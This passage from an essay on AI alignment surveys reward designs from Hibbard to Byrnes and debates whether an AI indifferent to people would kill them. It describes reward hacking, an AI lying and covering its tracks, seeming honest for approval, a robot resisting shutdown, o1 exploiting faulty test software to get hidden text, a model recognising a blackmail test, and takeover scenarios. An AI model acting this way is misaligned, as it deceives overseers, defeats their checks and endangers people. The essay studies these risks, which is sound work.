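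A superintelligence could certainly tell the difference, but in the 2001 design its knowledge would not affect its reward, because the recognizer finished learning before the superintelligence existed. Similarly, a forger knows that his banknotes are false but spends them anyway, because he only cares whether the shopkeeper accepts them. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in an email the day before Hibbard's, writing that an AI is its code and does not look the code over and hand it back if it does the wrong thing.

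The second part of the objection would apply even if the recognizer were perfect. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one, as *Magical Categories* puts it, could wire a person's face into a permanent smile and then start making copies. A reader of the essay commented that such a machine would have a strong reason to behave well while weak, because the smiles it could earn honestly were trivial compared with those it could manufacture later.

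Hibbard had already changed the plan by then. In a 2004 paper he proposed that the machine keep learning what happiness looks like, and that the people it currently recognized reward it when they agreed with its judgment. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) also replaced immediate pleasure with long-term life satisfaction as the goal. The machine would try to help the least happy people first, and it would have no anger or jealousy. To stop it from killing incurably miserable people, Hibbard suggested continuing to count the dead at the lowest possible level of happiness.

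That last rule removes the reason to kill the man whose score is 2, since his death would lower it to 0. But it works badly with the rule about helping the least happy. Once anyone had died, the lowest score would be 0 forever, and nothing the machine did for the living could raise it. Hibbard noticed that one inconsolable person might similarly keep the machine from helping anyone else, but he hoped a superintelligence could console everyone.

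Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the old plan and the new one. If people's agreement defined happiness, the machine could produce that agreement itself, perhaps by making vast numbers of things that resembled a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about a hydrogen atom.

Soares (2015) explains in *The Value Learning Problem* why adding rules does not solve this. The goal of Hibbard's machine is a high count of happy-looking things. If the programmers require that these be real humans, the machine drugs people, and if they forbid drugs, it stimulates people's pleasure centres directly. Each rule blocks one method, and the machine searches for another. Much simpler programs already find solutions nobody expected. Soares describes one that was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit but instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby machines.

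Hibbard conceded the point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). By then he had a different design, which he develops in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) and summarizes in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (2019). The machine first learns about the world, including what each person values, without acting. A second version then takes over and acts. It shows possible futures to simulations of the people alive now, who score them from 0 to 1. Because the scores reflect the values people have today, the machine gains nothing by drugging them into approving of the outcome later.

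Before adding up these scores, the machine puts each one through a curve that flattens as it rises, so that helping a dissatisfied person counts for more than helping a satisfied one. If the curve were a square root, raising someone from 0.1 to 0.2 would add 0.13 to the total, while raising someone from 0.8 to 0.9 would add only 0.05. Hibbard calls the curve a hack and says nobody could run the design in practice. He also leaves open how people today would judge a future in which their own values had changed.

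The later design is safer against drugs and mannequins, but it no longer copies an instinct. Its machine uses people's preferences only as information to look up.

### Byrnes's reward function

Byrnes returned to social instincts in his 2026 post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which starts from an imagined emergency. Somebody has discovered how the human cortex produces intelligence and has built a machine that learns the same way. The machine is ruthless, and will lie and cover its tracks to get its reward. Its programmers realize this and ask Byrnes what code to write. Rival groups are at most a year or two behind them. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, so he is looking for plans that are "doomed" rather than "super-doomed".

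Such a machine would build a model of the world by predicting what it is about to see and hear. It would use the model to imagine the results of possible plans, estimate how rewarding each would be, and carry out the plan with the best estimate. The machine would learn its beliefs and plans for itself, so the programmers could not write them. They could write the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each experience brings, and Byrnes regards this as by far the most important place to intervene.

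He would keep the rewards for sympathy and approval and leave out the two hostile ones. The simplest way would be to set the friend-or-enemy setting permanently to "friend" for everyone. A machine without spite could still stop a bully, because sympathy for the victim would motivate it to plan a way to intervene.

In Byrnes's theory, people detect what others feel by faintly feeling the same thing themselves. A machine that could not feel spite might then fail to notice it in someone about to hurt another person. Byrnes allows that the machine might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

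The programmers would also have to connect the rewards to people's actual feelings, so the machine needs concepts of human emotions that the reward function can read. It could have emotions of its own and use them to recognize other people's, as Byrnes thinks humans do. Or it could learn about emotions by watching people on YouTube, after which researchers would search the network for a concept such as embarrassment and label it. Byrnes leans towards the second method. The machine must then use these concepts when it thinks about somebody, so he would reward it for paying attention to people.

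A machine could learn sympathy from videos alone, but it couldn't learn to want approval that way, because the people in them aren't thinking about the machine. It would have to talk to people who could be pleased or annoyed with it. Byrnes suggests that programmers could choose whom it admired by using an ordinary face or voice recognizer to identify those people.

### Why sympathy would not be enough

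A machine with only the sympathy reward would want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. This is a consequentialist motive, and it does not distinguish between the pleasure of a good life and the pleasure of a drug. Byrnes thinks a powerful machine with this motive might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Unlike the machine with the smiley faces, it would be right that these people were happy. It might even kill everyone and fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure.

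A daughter cares for her elderly father, who is often lonely and in some pain but wants to stay in his own house. If she only wanted him to feel good, she would move him somewhere with better sedatives. Sympathy makes her sad when he is sad, but a different motive makes her ask him before she moves him.

Byrnes thinks that scruples can come from a desire for approval. Most people admire those who keep promises and respect other people's wishes, so someone who wants their approval may come to take pride in doing these things. The pride attaches to the act itself, so it can work as a scruple. A woman who is proud of her honesty, for example, doesn't weigh the consequences each time she could lie.

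Byrnes thinks scruples are also necessary for getting useful advice from a machine. If a machine wants only to please whoever hears its plan, it will offer a plan that sounds good, whether or not it would work, and experts already disagree about which plans for controlling AI would work. If it wants people to be pleased in the long run, it has a reason to take over the world and alter their brains until they are. Byrnes knows of no purely goal-driven machine that would help, and he thinks only pride of this kind can produce scrupulous honesty and sincere helpfulness.

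### Where the design could fail

The machine might care about the wrong beings. Byrnes believes people have innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, ways of walking, the sound of speech and soft touch. These detectors reliably respond to a person's family and not to bacteria, but individuals and cultures differ about cases in between, such as flies. If the machine's detectors missed people, it might care about them as little as people care about bacteria. If the detectors responded too easily, it might use resources to comfort teddy bears instead of helping humans.

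Better detectors would not fully solve this, because people also change their minds about what deserves sympathy. Someone who thinks of bees as little automatons may start to care about them after reading an essay or noticing that her friends care. Byrnes speculates that realistic statues seemed alive to adults in the ancient Near East, which would help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols. He is inclined to tune the machine to people and let animals benefit from people's concern for them. The welfare of pigs would then depend on human generosity, which so far has not protected them well.

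He spends the longest on the worry that honesty depends on a chance of getting caught, and works through it in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist thinks the theory that people generally act to maximize their future prestige is exaggerated but partly true. A superintelligence with that motive could brainwash everybody into adoring it. The pessimist also uses Byrnes's own honesty as an example. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feels ashamed, and he imagines this because it could happen. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody could ever detect, so it would not imagine being found out. The desire for approval may therefore restrain only people of similar power, who can catch and shame one another. The pessimist adds that people tend to go wrong when they have no company or have unchecked power over others, which suggests that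 pride restrains people only if they have occasional contact with others who might object.

The optimist replies that people can want to look good in the eyes of Jesus or a cartoon character. Nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character, so wanting to look good can't just be a plan for getting praise. The optimist also argues that Byrnes fears failing to be honest and correct because he is proud of being both. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet it hardly bothers him to disagree with people in public and annoy them if he is confident that he is right. As for power, Lee Kuan Yew held a great deal of it in Singapore for thirty years and, the optimist says, stayed fairly sane and humble. If human pride does need occasional correction, engineers might find and change the part of the mechanism responsible.

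Byrnes concludes that some scruples can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right kind of mind. Of the optimist's arguments, the one about public disagreement is better because it separates two motives that usually go together. But it rests on one man's account of his own mind, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most. Lee's example is weak evidence because he had to consider voters, colleagues and foreign governments. The pessimist's evidence has the same weakness. No human has ever been wholly beyond the reach of other people, so we can't learn from human history how pride would affect a mind that was.

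Byrnes himself also raises a problem with the suggestion that engineers could adjust the mechanism. If people keep correcting the machine's feelings about what counts as honest, it will eventually invent something new that they misjudge, and it will learn their mistake. If they stop correcting it, the world and the machine's understanding of it will keep changing until its old feelings no longer attach to the right things. For example, a machine that learned about lying from conversations might have no reaction to a misleading edit of somebody's memory. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable, but if he has to choose, he mostly prefers continued correction because people already live that way.

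The last failure on his list is that a machine's goals about outcomes may slowly overcome its scruples. Suppose the machine wants everybody to be in bliss and also wants to respect social norms. It might follow every norm while changing the norms a little each year, until forcing drugs on people became respectable. The optimist objects that a machine with scruples would be smart enough to notice what it was doing, and would count it as a reason to stop. The pessimist answers that human culture has drifted a long way without anyone planning it. But as the optimist says, that drift happened because nobody was in charge, whereas a single superintelligence could see it coming.

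The optimist also argues that some strength of sympathy must be both useful and safe, since the machine forces bliss on everybody if sympathy is too strong and ignores it if it is weak enough. The pessimist accepts this a little too quickly. Suppose that a scruple against drugging people carries a penalty of 10, and that sympathy counts the pleasure gained multiplied by a strength w. With today's drugs the gain is 5, so at w = 1 the machine refrains. If it invents a drug with a gain of 500, it will refrain only if w is below 0.02. At that strength, comforting a widow, with a gain of 3, counts for less than 0.06, and the machine may not bother. A range that is safe for one set of options can be useless or dangerous for another, unless the penalty grows with the pleasure gained or the scruple rules the act out altogether.

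Byrnes agrees that the balance could fail in practice, and claims only that the problem can be solved in principle. He gives no method for finding the right strength.

### Which virtues a machine would be proud of

Because so much depends on pride, it matters what the machine is proud of. Byrnes describes two ways a man named Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the first, Bob's friends admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it to win their admiration and eventually becomes proud of his knowledge. In the second, Bob starts out loving wine, so he admires other people who love it and comes to be proud of being one of them.

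The first way is easier to engineer and, Byrnes thinks, worse. Suppose the programmers make the machine admire a man named Hugh, who approves whenever he believes the machine is being honest, whether or not it is. The machine's rewards from him always involve his looking pleased, even when it hasn't told the truth. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because it immediately affects how Hugh reacts. The machine might therefore become an ordinary status-seeker, willing to lie for approval. Language models that learn from people's ratings already have a mild form of this problem, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

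Byrnes therefore prefers the second way, and suggests starting from a dislike of being confused. A machine that hated confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to admire clear and truthful people, and then to take pride in sharing what it had worked out. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would have read-only access to books and websites, and would tell people what it thought they should do about more dangerous machines, whether or not they wanted to hear it. He admits it would share much of his own temperament.

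Byrnes compares this with a corrigible assistant that helps people do whatever they were already doing, and thinks the assistant would be worse. Most people don't consider it kind or helpful to keep arguing with a friend who is badly mistaken, so a machine that was proud of being helpful might flatter instead. But an AI that won't drop an argument could be dangerous if it is wrong and very persuasive. Byrnes recognizes this danger, and also that people might ignore the AI when it is right. The plan is his favourite, but he says he hates it and expects it to fail.

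The step from disliking confusion to being honest with other people is the weakest in the design. Someone can dislike being confused and still deceive almost everyone, as a spy does. Byrnes attributes this step to a kind of cross-talk between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, but he is still quite uncertain about how it works. He once thought it came from a mistaken belief that other people like the same things as oneself, which would be a poor foundation because a clever machine would soon discover the mistake. He now thinks it may not depend on any false belief. Programmers have nothing definite to copy until someone finds the mechanism in people.

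### Maternal instincts, self-other overlap and having something to lose

In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, proposed giving AI maternal instincts. The appeal is that a mother is far more capable than her baby and still looks after it, which is the relationship people would want with a superintelligence. Hibbard made the same comparison in 2001, and the difficulties with his proposal apply here too. A mother responds to her baby's crying and smiling, but somebody would still have to write a rule that made a machine care about the child rather than the signals.

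Byrnes doubts that engineers gain much by talking about love. He thinks that love, lust, play and loneliness probably have separate circuits in the brain, but that the principles behind affectionate love are not interestingly different from those behind sympathy and approval. If he is right, Hinton's proposal describes a good result but not a different way to reach it.

A mother's instincts are also a doubtful model for dealing with adults. She rightly decides what her baby eats and when it sleeps, but a machine with the same instincts might override an adult's choices, for example by taking away his motorcycle. Maternal love is also selective. Hamilton's rule explains why a mother would make sacrifices for her own child that she would not make for a stranger's, so programmers who copied the instinct closely would have to find a way to make the machine treat eight billion unrelated people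 as its children.

Self-other overlap training aims more directly to make a model represent itself and others in similar ways. A developer could give a network pairs of sentences, such as "You want the ring" and "Bob wants the ring", measure how much its internal activity differs between them, and adjust its connections to shrink the difference. Proponents hope the model would then be as reluctant to deceive Bob as to deceive itself.

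Overlap of this sort may be useful, but it doesn't determine how the model will use it. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that a brief echo of another person's feelings underlies cruel reactions as well as kind ones. An envious man has to register that his neighbour is happy before that happiness can annoy him. Byrnes thinks empathy reliably leads to kindness only when the echo is strong and lasts long enough to become one's own mood, and even then a person may escape the feeling by ignoring the sufferer.

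The training could also reduce deception for the wrong reason. If a model confuses what Bob knows with the information it has, it will lie to him less, because lying requires keeping the two apart. It would also be worse at teaching him. A fair test would check that the model could still identify Bob's false beliefs, and then see whether it told him the truth even when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

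Man and Damasio (2019) and Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) propose that a machine must have something to lose before it can care about anyone. Consider a robot that has to keep its battery charged and its joints from overheating. Damage would be bad for this robot, whereas nothing is bad for a chess program, and the robot could use its own case to understand what damage means to someone else. On this view, a machine that has never been at risk can describe pain correctly without understanding why it matters.

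Vulnerability is clearly not enough to make a mind care about others, since psychopaths can be injured like anyone else and still don't care about other people's injuries. It is harder to say whether vulnerability is necessary. Byrnes's preferred method, in which researchers find the concept of distress in a network and attach a reward to it, does not obviously require the machine to suffer. But he is unsure whether his route to honest pride requires a machine with human-like emotions.

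The proposal also contradicts Hibbard's advice to give a machine no interests of its own. A robot that minds being damaged has a reason from the first day to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, even if it never develops empathy. Its makers would have to connect its feelings to people's feelings before it became strong enough to protect itself.

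## Whether a mind without these instincts would kill without scruple

If none of these designs works, people may have to live alongside very capable machines that feel no sympathy or shame. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans, and presents them as possibilities that people can still work to avoid. Whether a lack of social instincts would make such a future more likely depends on what reason a machine would have to kill.

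### Aims, means and side effects

An agent can kill someone as an aim, as a means or as a side effect. When a man poisons his brother out of hatred, the death is his aim. A burglar who shoots the only witness may have nothing against her, but he needs her dead to stay out of prison. A factory owner who dumps solvent in a river kills the people downstream as a side effect, and he gains nothing from their deaths.

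Killers differ in whether they would mind if the victim survived. A poisoner would have failed, and a burglar who tried to kill a witness would still be in danger, but a factory owner whose pollution kills people downstream wouldn't mind. A cheap filter might therefore save the people downstream, but saving the witness would take more than that.

A mind with no social instincts would lack hatred and the wish for revenge, which are common human reasons to want somebody dead. It would also lack the sympathy and the aversion to violence that might make a burglar hesitate to kill. But the absence of a scruple is not a reason to kill. Most people have no scruple against smashing bricks, but they rarely do it without a reason, such as needing half a brick. A machine with no objection to killing would kill only if people's deaths, or something that caused them, helped it get what it wanted. The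 claim from 1996 that such minds might kill without scruple therefore needs a further premise about what they want and what people have that would be useful to them.

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) warns against predicting what a mind will do from its abilities alone, without asking what it would want to do. In his example, which LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy* quotes, someone reasons that more intelligent people can make larger cheesecakes, that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning leaves out whether anybody would want to make them. LessWrong adds the examples of one person who argues that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, and another who argues that somebody should because it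 could save millions of lives. Both assume that the AI would choose to do what it could do.

People easily attribute their own motives to other kinds of mind. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) recalls old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive, took this for a fact about her, and probably never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. Someone who expects a machine to resent its makers, or to feel a pang of conscience before killing them, may be making the same mistake. Yudkowsky thinks the range of possible minds is so wide that two AIs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. If so, knowing only that something is an AI tells us very little about whether it would kill.

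### The argument from indifference

Nate Soares supplies the missing premise in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is about an AI that is truly indifferent to humans and to all other sentient life. His argument needs five premises:

1. The AI has a goal that it could always pursue better with more matter or energy.
2. People's bodies, their land or the sunlight they live on would provide some.
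3. Taking these things would gain the AI more than it would cost.
4. Nobody could stop it.
5. Nothing else the AI wants, and no scruple, counts against taking them.

If all five premises are true, the AI takes what it can use and people die. A lack of scruples is only part of the fifth premise. An AI without scruples might still leave people alive because it enjoyed watching them.

Soares starts from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI need not hate people to have another use for their atoms. But Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, written for an AI to read, puts the expected usefulness of those atoms to the AI at less than one part in ten billion. Losing sunlight is a more serious danger. If an AI surrounded the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched a human being.

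Living things also contain energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked this for years. If he is right, burning every plant and animal on Earth would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, which is little for a machine that expects to run for millions of years. Soares replies that the AI could take both the Sun and the biosphere. Any net gain, however small, would be enough reason for an indifferent AI, just as a builder who cares nothing about ants doesn't need an important reason to pave over their nest.

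Soares gives another reason an AI might kill people as a means to an end. People who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter objected that even several superintelligent guards for each person would use little of the AI's energy. This is a good objection if the AI already controls the planet, but an AI still fighting for control might have no guards to spare.

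The first premise is not obvious, because an AI might collect a few gigawatts and stop, much as many people stop working once they have enough money. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) answers that companies would go on to build other AIs. If OpenAI built one that ran off into the woods with a single solar panel, the company would call it a failure and try again. He also argues that laziness may not last, since a lazy person's easiest option might be to build servants who weren't lazy. And if training gave an AI a hundred strange goals, a little more energy would probably always help with at least one of them.

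That last argument is also a reply to Forste's 1996 view that a mind with many projects would find violence a poor way to pursue them. Having many projects may well weaken any one destructive wish, but it also makes it more likely that one of the projects has no natural limit. A mind that wanted to compose a hundred symphonies, breed a blue rose and find the largest prime number would finish the symphonies and perhaps the rose, but because there is no largest prime, it could keep searching for one with all the energy of the Sun.

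Yudkowsky's argument still depends on a guess about training. He thinks a goal that covers the whole world is simpler than one with limits on place, time and effort, and so is more likely to arise by accident. That may be true, but limited goals are common. A person who wants to get a child to school by nine, for example, doesn't need the energy of another star. The first premise is therefore plausible for an AI with many accidental goals, but much less certain for one whose makers have managed to limit its goals.

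### Hall's superhuman psychopath

Hall calls an AI without a conscience a "superhuman psychopath". By conscience he means both the moral machinery a mind is born with and the ethics it learns from its culture. He thinks building such a machine would be unwise, but he is almost certain that somebody will, because the military does not want machines that question orders on moral grounds and companies want profit.

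In Hall's version of the premise about resources, if two agents with different goals can use the same thing, each will do better by using it than by leaving it to the other. He concludes that any goal makes an agent self-interested to some extent. This applies even if both agents want the good of humanity but understand it differently, just as two charities may compete fiercely for the same bequest.

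The comparison with a psychopath usefully shows that a clever agent can know what others consider wrong and not care. But a human psychopath wants much the same things as other people, including money, sex and admiration. He has to get these from people, which gives him particular reasons to rob and deceive them. A machine that only wanted to prove theorems would not have those particular reasons.

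A human psychopath also needs other people to grow his food, repair his house and take out his appendix. He would not last long if everybody else died, and he has no way of killing them all anyway. By contrast, a superhuman machine with its own factories might have no interest in hurting anyone and no need for anyone to survive. Thinking of it as a psychopath would therefore lead us to overestimate its small-scale cruelty and perhaps underestimate the danger it poses on a large scale.

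Hall expected many AIs with different goals, rather than one machine that dominated the world. He thought that about ten years would pass between the first truly general AIs and AIs much more capable than people. These AIs could recognize one another, avoid cheats and prosper by cooperating, much as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But Hall also saw that AIs might differ in ability much more than people do, and that an early lead could help one of them acquire resources faster than the rest. This could remove the pressure to cooperate, because the strongest AI would have little to fear from the others or from humans, who would be the weakest players.

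### Trade and dependence on humans

Hall's hopes rest partly on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys. If you give him 12 widgets for his 8 doohickeys, you end up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe gets 12 widgets for eight hours' work instead of twelve. Hall infers that AIs would gain from trading with people however productive the AIs became.

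The example assumes that Joe will be there whether or not you trade with him. In two hours you could make either his 8 doohickeys or 16 widgets, so his day's work is worth at most 16 widgets to you. Now suppose he eats food worth 20 widgets a day, and you could have that food if he were gone. You would be better off without him, even though trading with him is better than letting him sit idle.

Yudkowsky argues that being able to do useful work would not be enough to protect people from an AI. A horse could still pull a cart after people invented cars, but it wasn't always worth its hay, and many horses went to glue factories. He also points out that comparative advantage did not protect Native Americans, because Europeans could gain more by taking their land than by trading with them. People would be safe on purely economic grounds only if they could turn the sunlight that reaches Earth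 into more of what an AI wanted than the AI could produce with the same sunlight, and it would be strange if they could.

The remaining horses are kept mostly because people like them. Soares makes the same observation, and adds that an AI would stop trading with a person once it could rearrange the person's atoms into a better trading partner. Until then, an AI that needed people to make its chips and run its power stations could not kill them all without ruining its own plans. But this protects only as many people as the AI needs, for as long as it needs them, and it might meanwhile work on needing fewer.

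Several readers objected that Soares wrote as if one AI would be in charge of everything. If there were many, they suggested, perhaps some would find humans useful as customers or as allies against the others. Another reader answered that the AIs could agree to divide the world among themselves without including humans in the negotiations. One reader compared them to the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another while conquering everybody else. The critics replied that AIs might find it no easier to cooperate with one another than with people, particularly if people had AI tools of their own. Competition among AIs could give humans some bargaining power, but judging by history, the weakest party probably wouldn't keep it for long.

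### Whether a very small amount of kindness would be enough

Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thought the argument should be about quantities. A powerful AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people, so even a little concern for them might be enough. How little depends on exactly how much the AI would give up.

Suppose that an AI surrounds the Sun with collectors and considers leaving a hole so that light can still reach the Earth. The Earth's radius, R, is about 6.4 million metres, and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 150 billion metres. From the Sun, the Earth looks like a disc of area πR². At that distance, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so the Earth's share is

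πR²/4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Let the value of the Sun's whole output to the AI be 1, and suppose that half the energy is worth half as much. Let w be the value it puts on human survival, measured on the same scale. If it closes the hole, it gets 1. If it leaves the hole open, it gets 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + w. It will therefore spare the Earth when

w > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

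Someone who earned $50,000 a year and gave human survival this weight would pay about two thousandths of a cent a year for it.

The threshold may be even lower, because a superintelligence could eventually use other stars, so sparing the Earth might mainly delay it. Christiano guessed that keeping the planet livable would slow an AI down by roughly a month. If the AI expected to use its resources at a steady rate for ten billion years, a month would be about 8 parts in a trillion of the total. He estimated the gain from killing humans at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on the environment, on strangers they hardly care about, and on gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

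An AI could also save the people without saving the planet. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. This is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food might take a hundred times as much power. An AI with w at one in a trillion would not leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, but it would have reason to feed people in a shelter, where they would survive but lose every forest and ocean.

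Yudkowsky argues that an AI that cared nothing about people wouldn't give up even the Earth's small share of the Sun's output for them, in reply to arguments that the solar system is large enough for an AI to spare the Earth. He compares that share to $77 out of the roughly $170 billion that the businessman Bernard Arnault had at the time. Arnault would never notice the loss of $77, but he does not send it to everyone who would like it. He could spend it on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, but Yudkowsky says that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

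He adds that random generosity would not help much. Arnault could make about 2.2 billion purchases of $77 before running out of money, and there are vastly more things he might buy. In the formula, w for any particular purpose would probably be zero unless something had caused the AI to care about it.

This refutes the claim that people would be safe merely because the solar system is large. It doesn't refute Christiano, who never said that an AI with no concern for people would spare them just because doing so took few resources. He thinks human survival differs from a purpose picked at random, because humans would have created the AI, interacted with it and been important actors in its world. Minds that form their preferences in a messy way could easily end up caring slightly about them. He could understand someone who put the chance of this at 50%, but not someone who put it at 10%.

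Soares replied that it was moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but that this might not keep actual humans alive. People who set out to preserve nature might still redesign it to stop animals suffering or to suit their own taste. An AI that cared slightly about humans might replace them with improved versions. Soares therefore thinks that making a superintelligence care even a tiny bit, and lastingly, would be almost as hard as making it care properly.

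He is right that a fondness for human-like things would not be enough. But concern for particular people is a fairly ordinary motive, and it doesn't require knowing everything that is good for them. Someone who takes in a stray dog may be wrong about what makes dogs happy and still see that this one doesn't want to be killed and replaced by a better dog.

One commenter suggested that an AI whose values came partly from human culture might have a scruple about violating other beings' boundaries, rather than a fondness for them. It would not want to create humans if none existed, but it would respect the boundaries of those who did. This scruple would stop it from replacing people with Soares's improved humans, since replacing someone clearly violates their boundaries. But like the scruple against drugging people, it would hold at high stakes only if it ruled the act out altogether.

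Another of the AI's desires may also outweigh a very small w. Plenty of people feel some kindness towards cows but eat them regularly, because they like beef more than they like cows. If the AI wanted to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, w would have to exceed the value of the data centre as well as that of the sunlight.

The other difficulty is competition. An AI with no rivals loses almost nothing by delaying for a month. If two AIs are racing to claim the same resources, the one that stops for a month to protect people might lose half of everything, so w would have to be 0.5 for it to stop. Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than an indifferent AI killing people for resources. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage so quickly that there would be no long struggle. If he is right,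 one of the main reasons an AI with a little kindness might still kill people would not apply.

### How the causes of death compare

Ryan Greenblatt makes rough estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). By takeover, he means that AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. His figures concern only what happens after that, and say nothing about how likely it is. His three main causes of death closely match the three ways of killing:

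| Way of killing | How it would happen | Chance of human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| As a side effect | The AIs' industry makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
| As a means | Killing people helps the AIs take power or keep it | 5% |
| As an aim | The AIs want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to death | 4% |

Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. If humanity survived, Greenblatt would still expect about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly half.

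The side-effect figure would be much higher if he expected the AIs to be indifferent. He thinks it about 85% likely that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because another powerful agent, such as aliens they might meet later, would reward them for it. He gives about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another or never got round to acting on it. This leaves a chance of 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%, that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

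The numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort. A reader who accepted most of his reasoning gave only a 10 to 15% chance that AIs would care at all, which would make extinction far more likely. The reader mainly reasoned that if developers had managed to make an AI care about real people in a way that survived superintelligence, a takeover would probably not have happened.

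The division between deaths that are side effects, means and aims is more useful than the percentages. A tiny motive can prevent deaths that are side effects, because preventing them takes few resources. Greenblatt thinks it would do little to prevent deaths that are a means or an aim, and that only a strong desire to keep people alive would be likely to help there. A weak AI might need to threaten people or kill those who could stop it, whereas a very strong one could protect itself in other ways. An AI with a little kindness might therefore be more dangerous while it is still struggling for power than after it has won.

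### What tests of present models can show

Yudkowsky cites a security test of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, as evidence that AIs will not be easygoing. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start, which should have made the task impossible. The model then found a fault in the surrounding test software, started the program itself and had it print the text. Yudkowsky argues that this persistence came from training on hard problems, which rewards a model for noticing its errors and trying another approach.

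The episode slightly supports the first premise of the argument from indifference, because it suggests that a model trained to solve problems may go further than its makers planned. It is no evidence for the fifth premise, because nobody would have been hurt, so it could not show whether o1 had a scruple against hurting people. The model also stopped once it had the text, as one would expect of a system with a limited task.

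A test of that premise has to offer the model something it wants that it can get by causing a death, and has to distinguish deaths that are a side effect from deaths that are a means. Suppose a model manages the electricity in a hospital and has a long calculation to finish. If it takes power from an occupied ward, the deaths are a side effect, and the test should then offer it a generator that would make the calculation slightly slower. A model that refused the generator would have a w close to zero. If it cut the power only when the patient was the engineer who planned to replace the model, his death would be a means, and offering the generator would not change what the model did.

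The usual objection to such scenes is that the model may treat them as fiction. It was trained on thousands of stories in which a computer turns on its crew, and it may simply be writing another. A similar doubt applies when the model spares the patient. It may have recognized the scene as a test, as the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the blackmail scenario, and chosen what the examiners hope to see.

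The objection is also less reassuring than it seems. A novelist who writes about a poisoning knows it is fictional, but a model that runs a real hospital receives its information as text, just as it does in a test, and may have no reliable way to tell a real hospital from a simulated one. If it would let a character die for the sake of the plot, its makers need some reason to think it would recognize a real patient.

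## How far human law rests on the fear of death

A man who sees nothing wrong with killing may still refrain because he expects to be arrested. In 1996, Hanson argued that such deterrence would keep AIs peaceful whatever they valued. Whether it would work on another kind of mind depends partly on why it works on people, and one old explanation is that they fear death.

### Hobbes's argument

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without a government. Even the weakest could kill the strongest, by a trick or with help from others. They would fight when two of them wanted the same thing, attack first for their own safety, and avenge insults, so everyone would live in constant fear of a violent death. Hobbes listed fear of death first among three passions that incline people to make peace, followed by the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning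 one by work. He thought peace also requires a power strong enough to keep everyone in awe, because promises get their strength only from fear of what will happen to those who break them.

Modern law seldom threatens anyone with death, but continued resistance to even a minor penalty can lead to it. Suppose a man refuses to pay a parking fine. A court adds to the fine, then sends bailiffs to take his car. If he blocks the garage door, the police arrest him, and if he reaches for a gun, they may shoot him. Nearly everyone gives in long before that, but they can all see where refusal leads. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* traces to Hobbes, Jeremy Bentham and John Austin the view that every legal duty has a sanction behind it, and that sanctions ultimately consist of physical coercion. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) quotes Austin's example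 of a condemned man who objects that the law is contrary to the law of God, and whom the court will hang anyway. On this view, someone who did not fear the last step would have no reason to give in at any earlier one.

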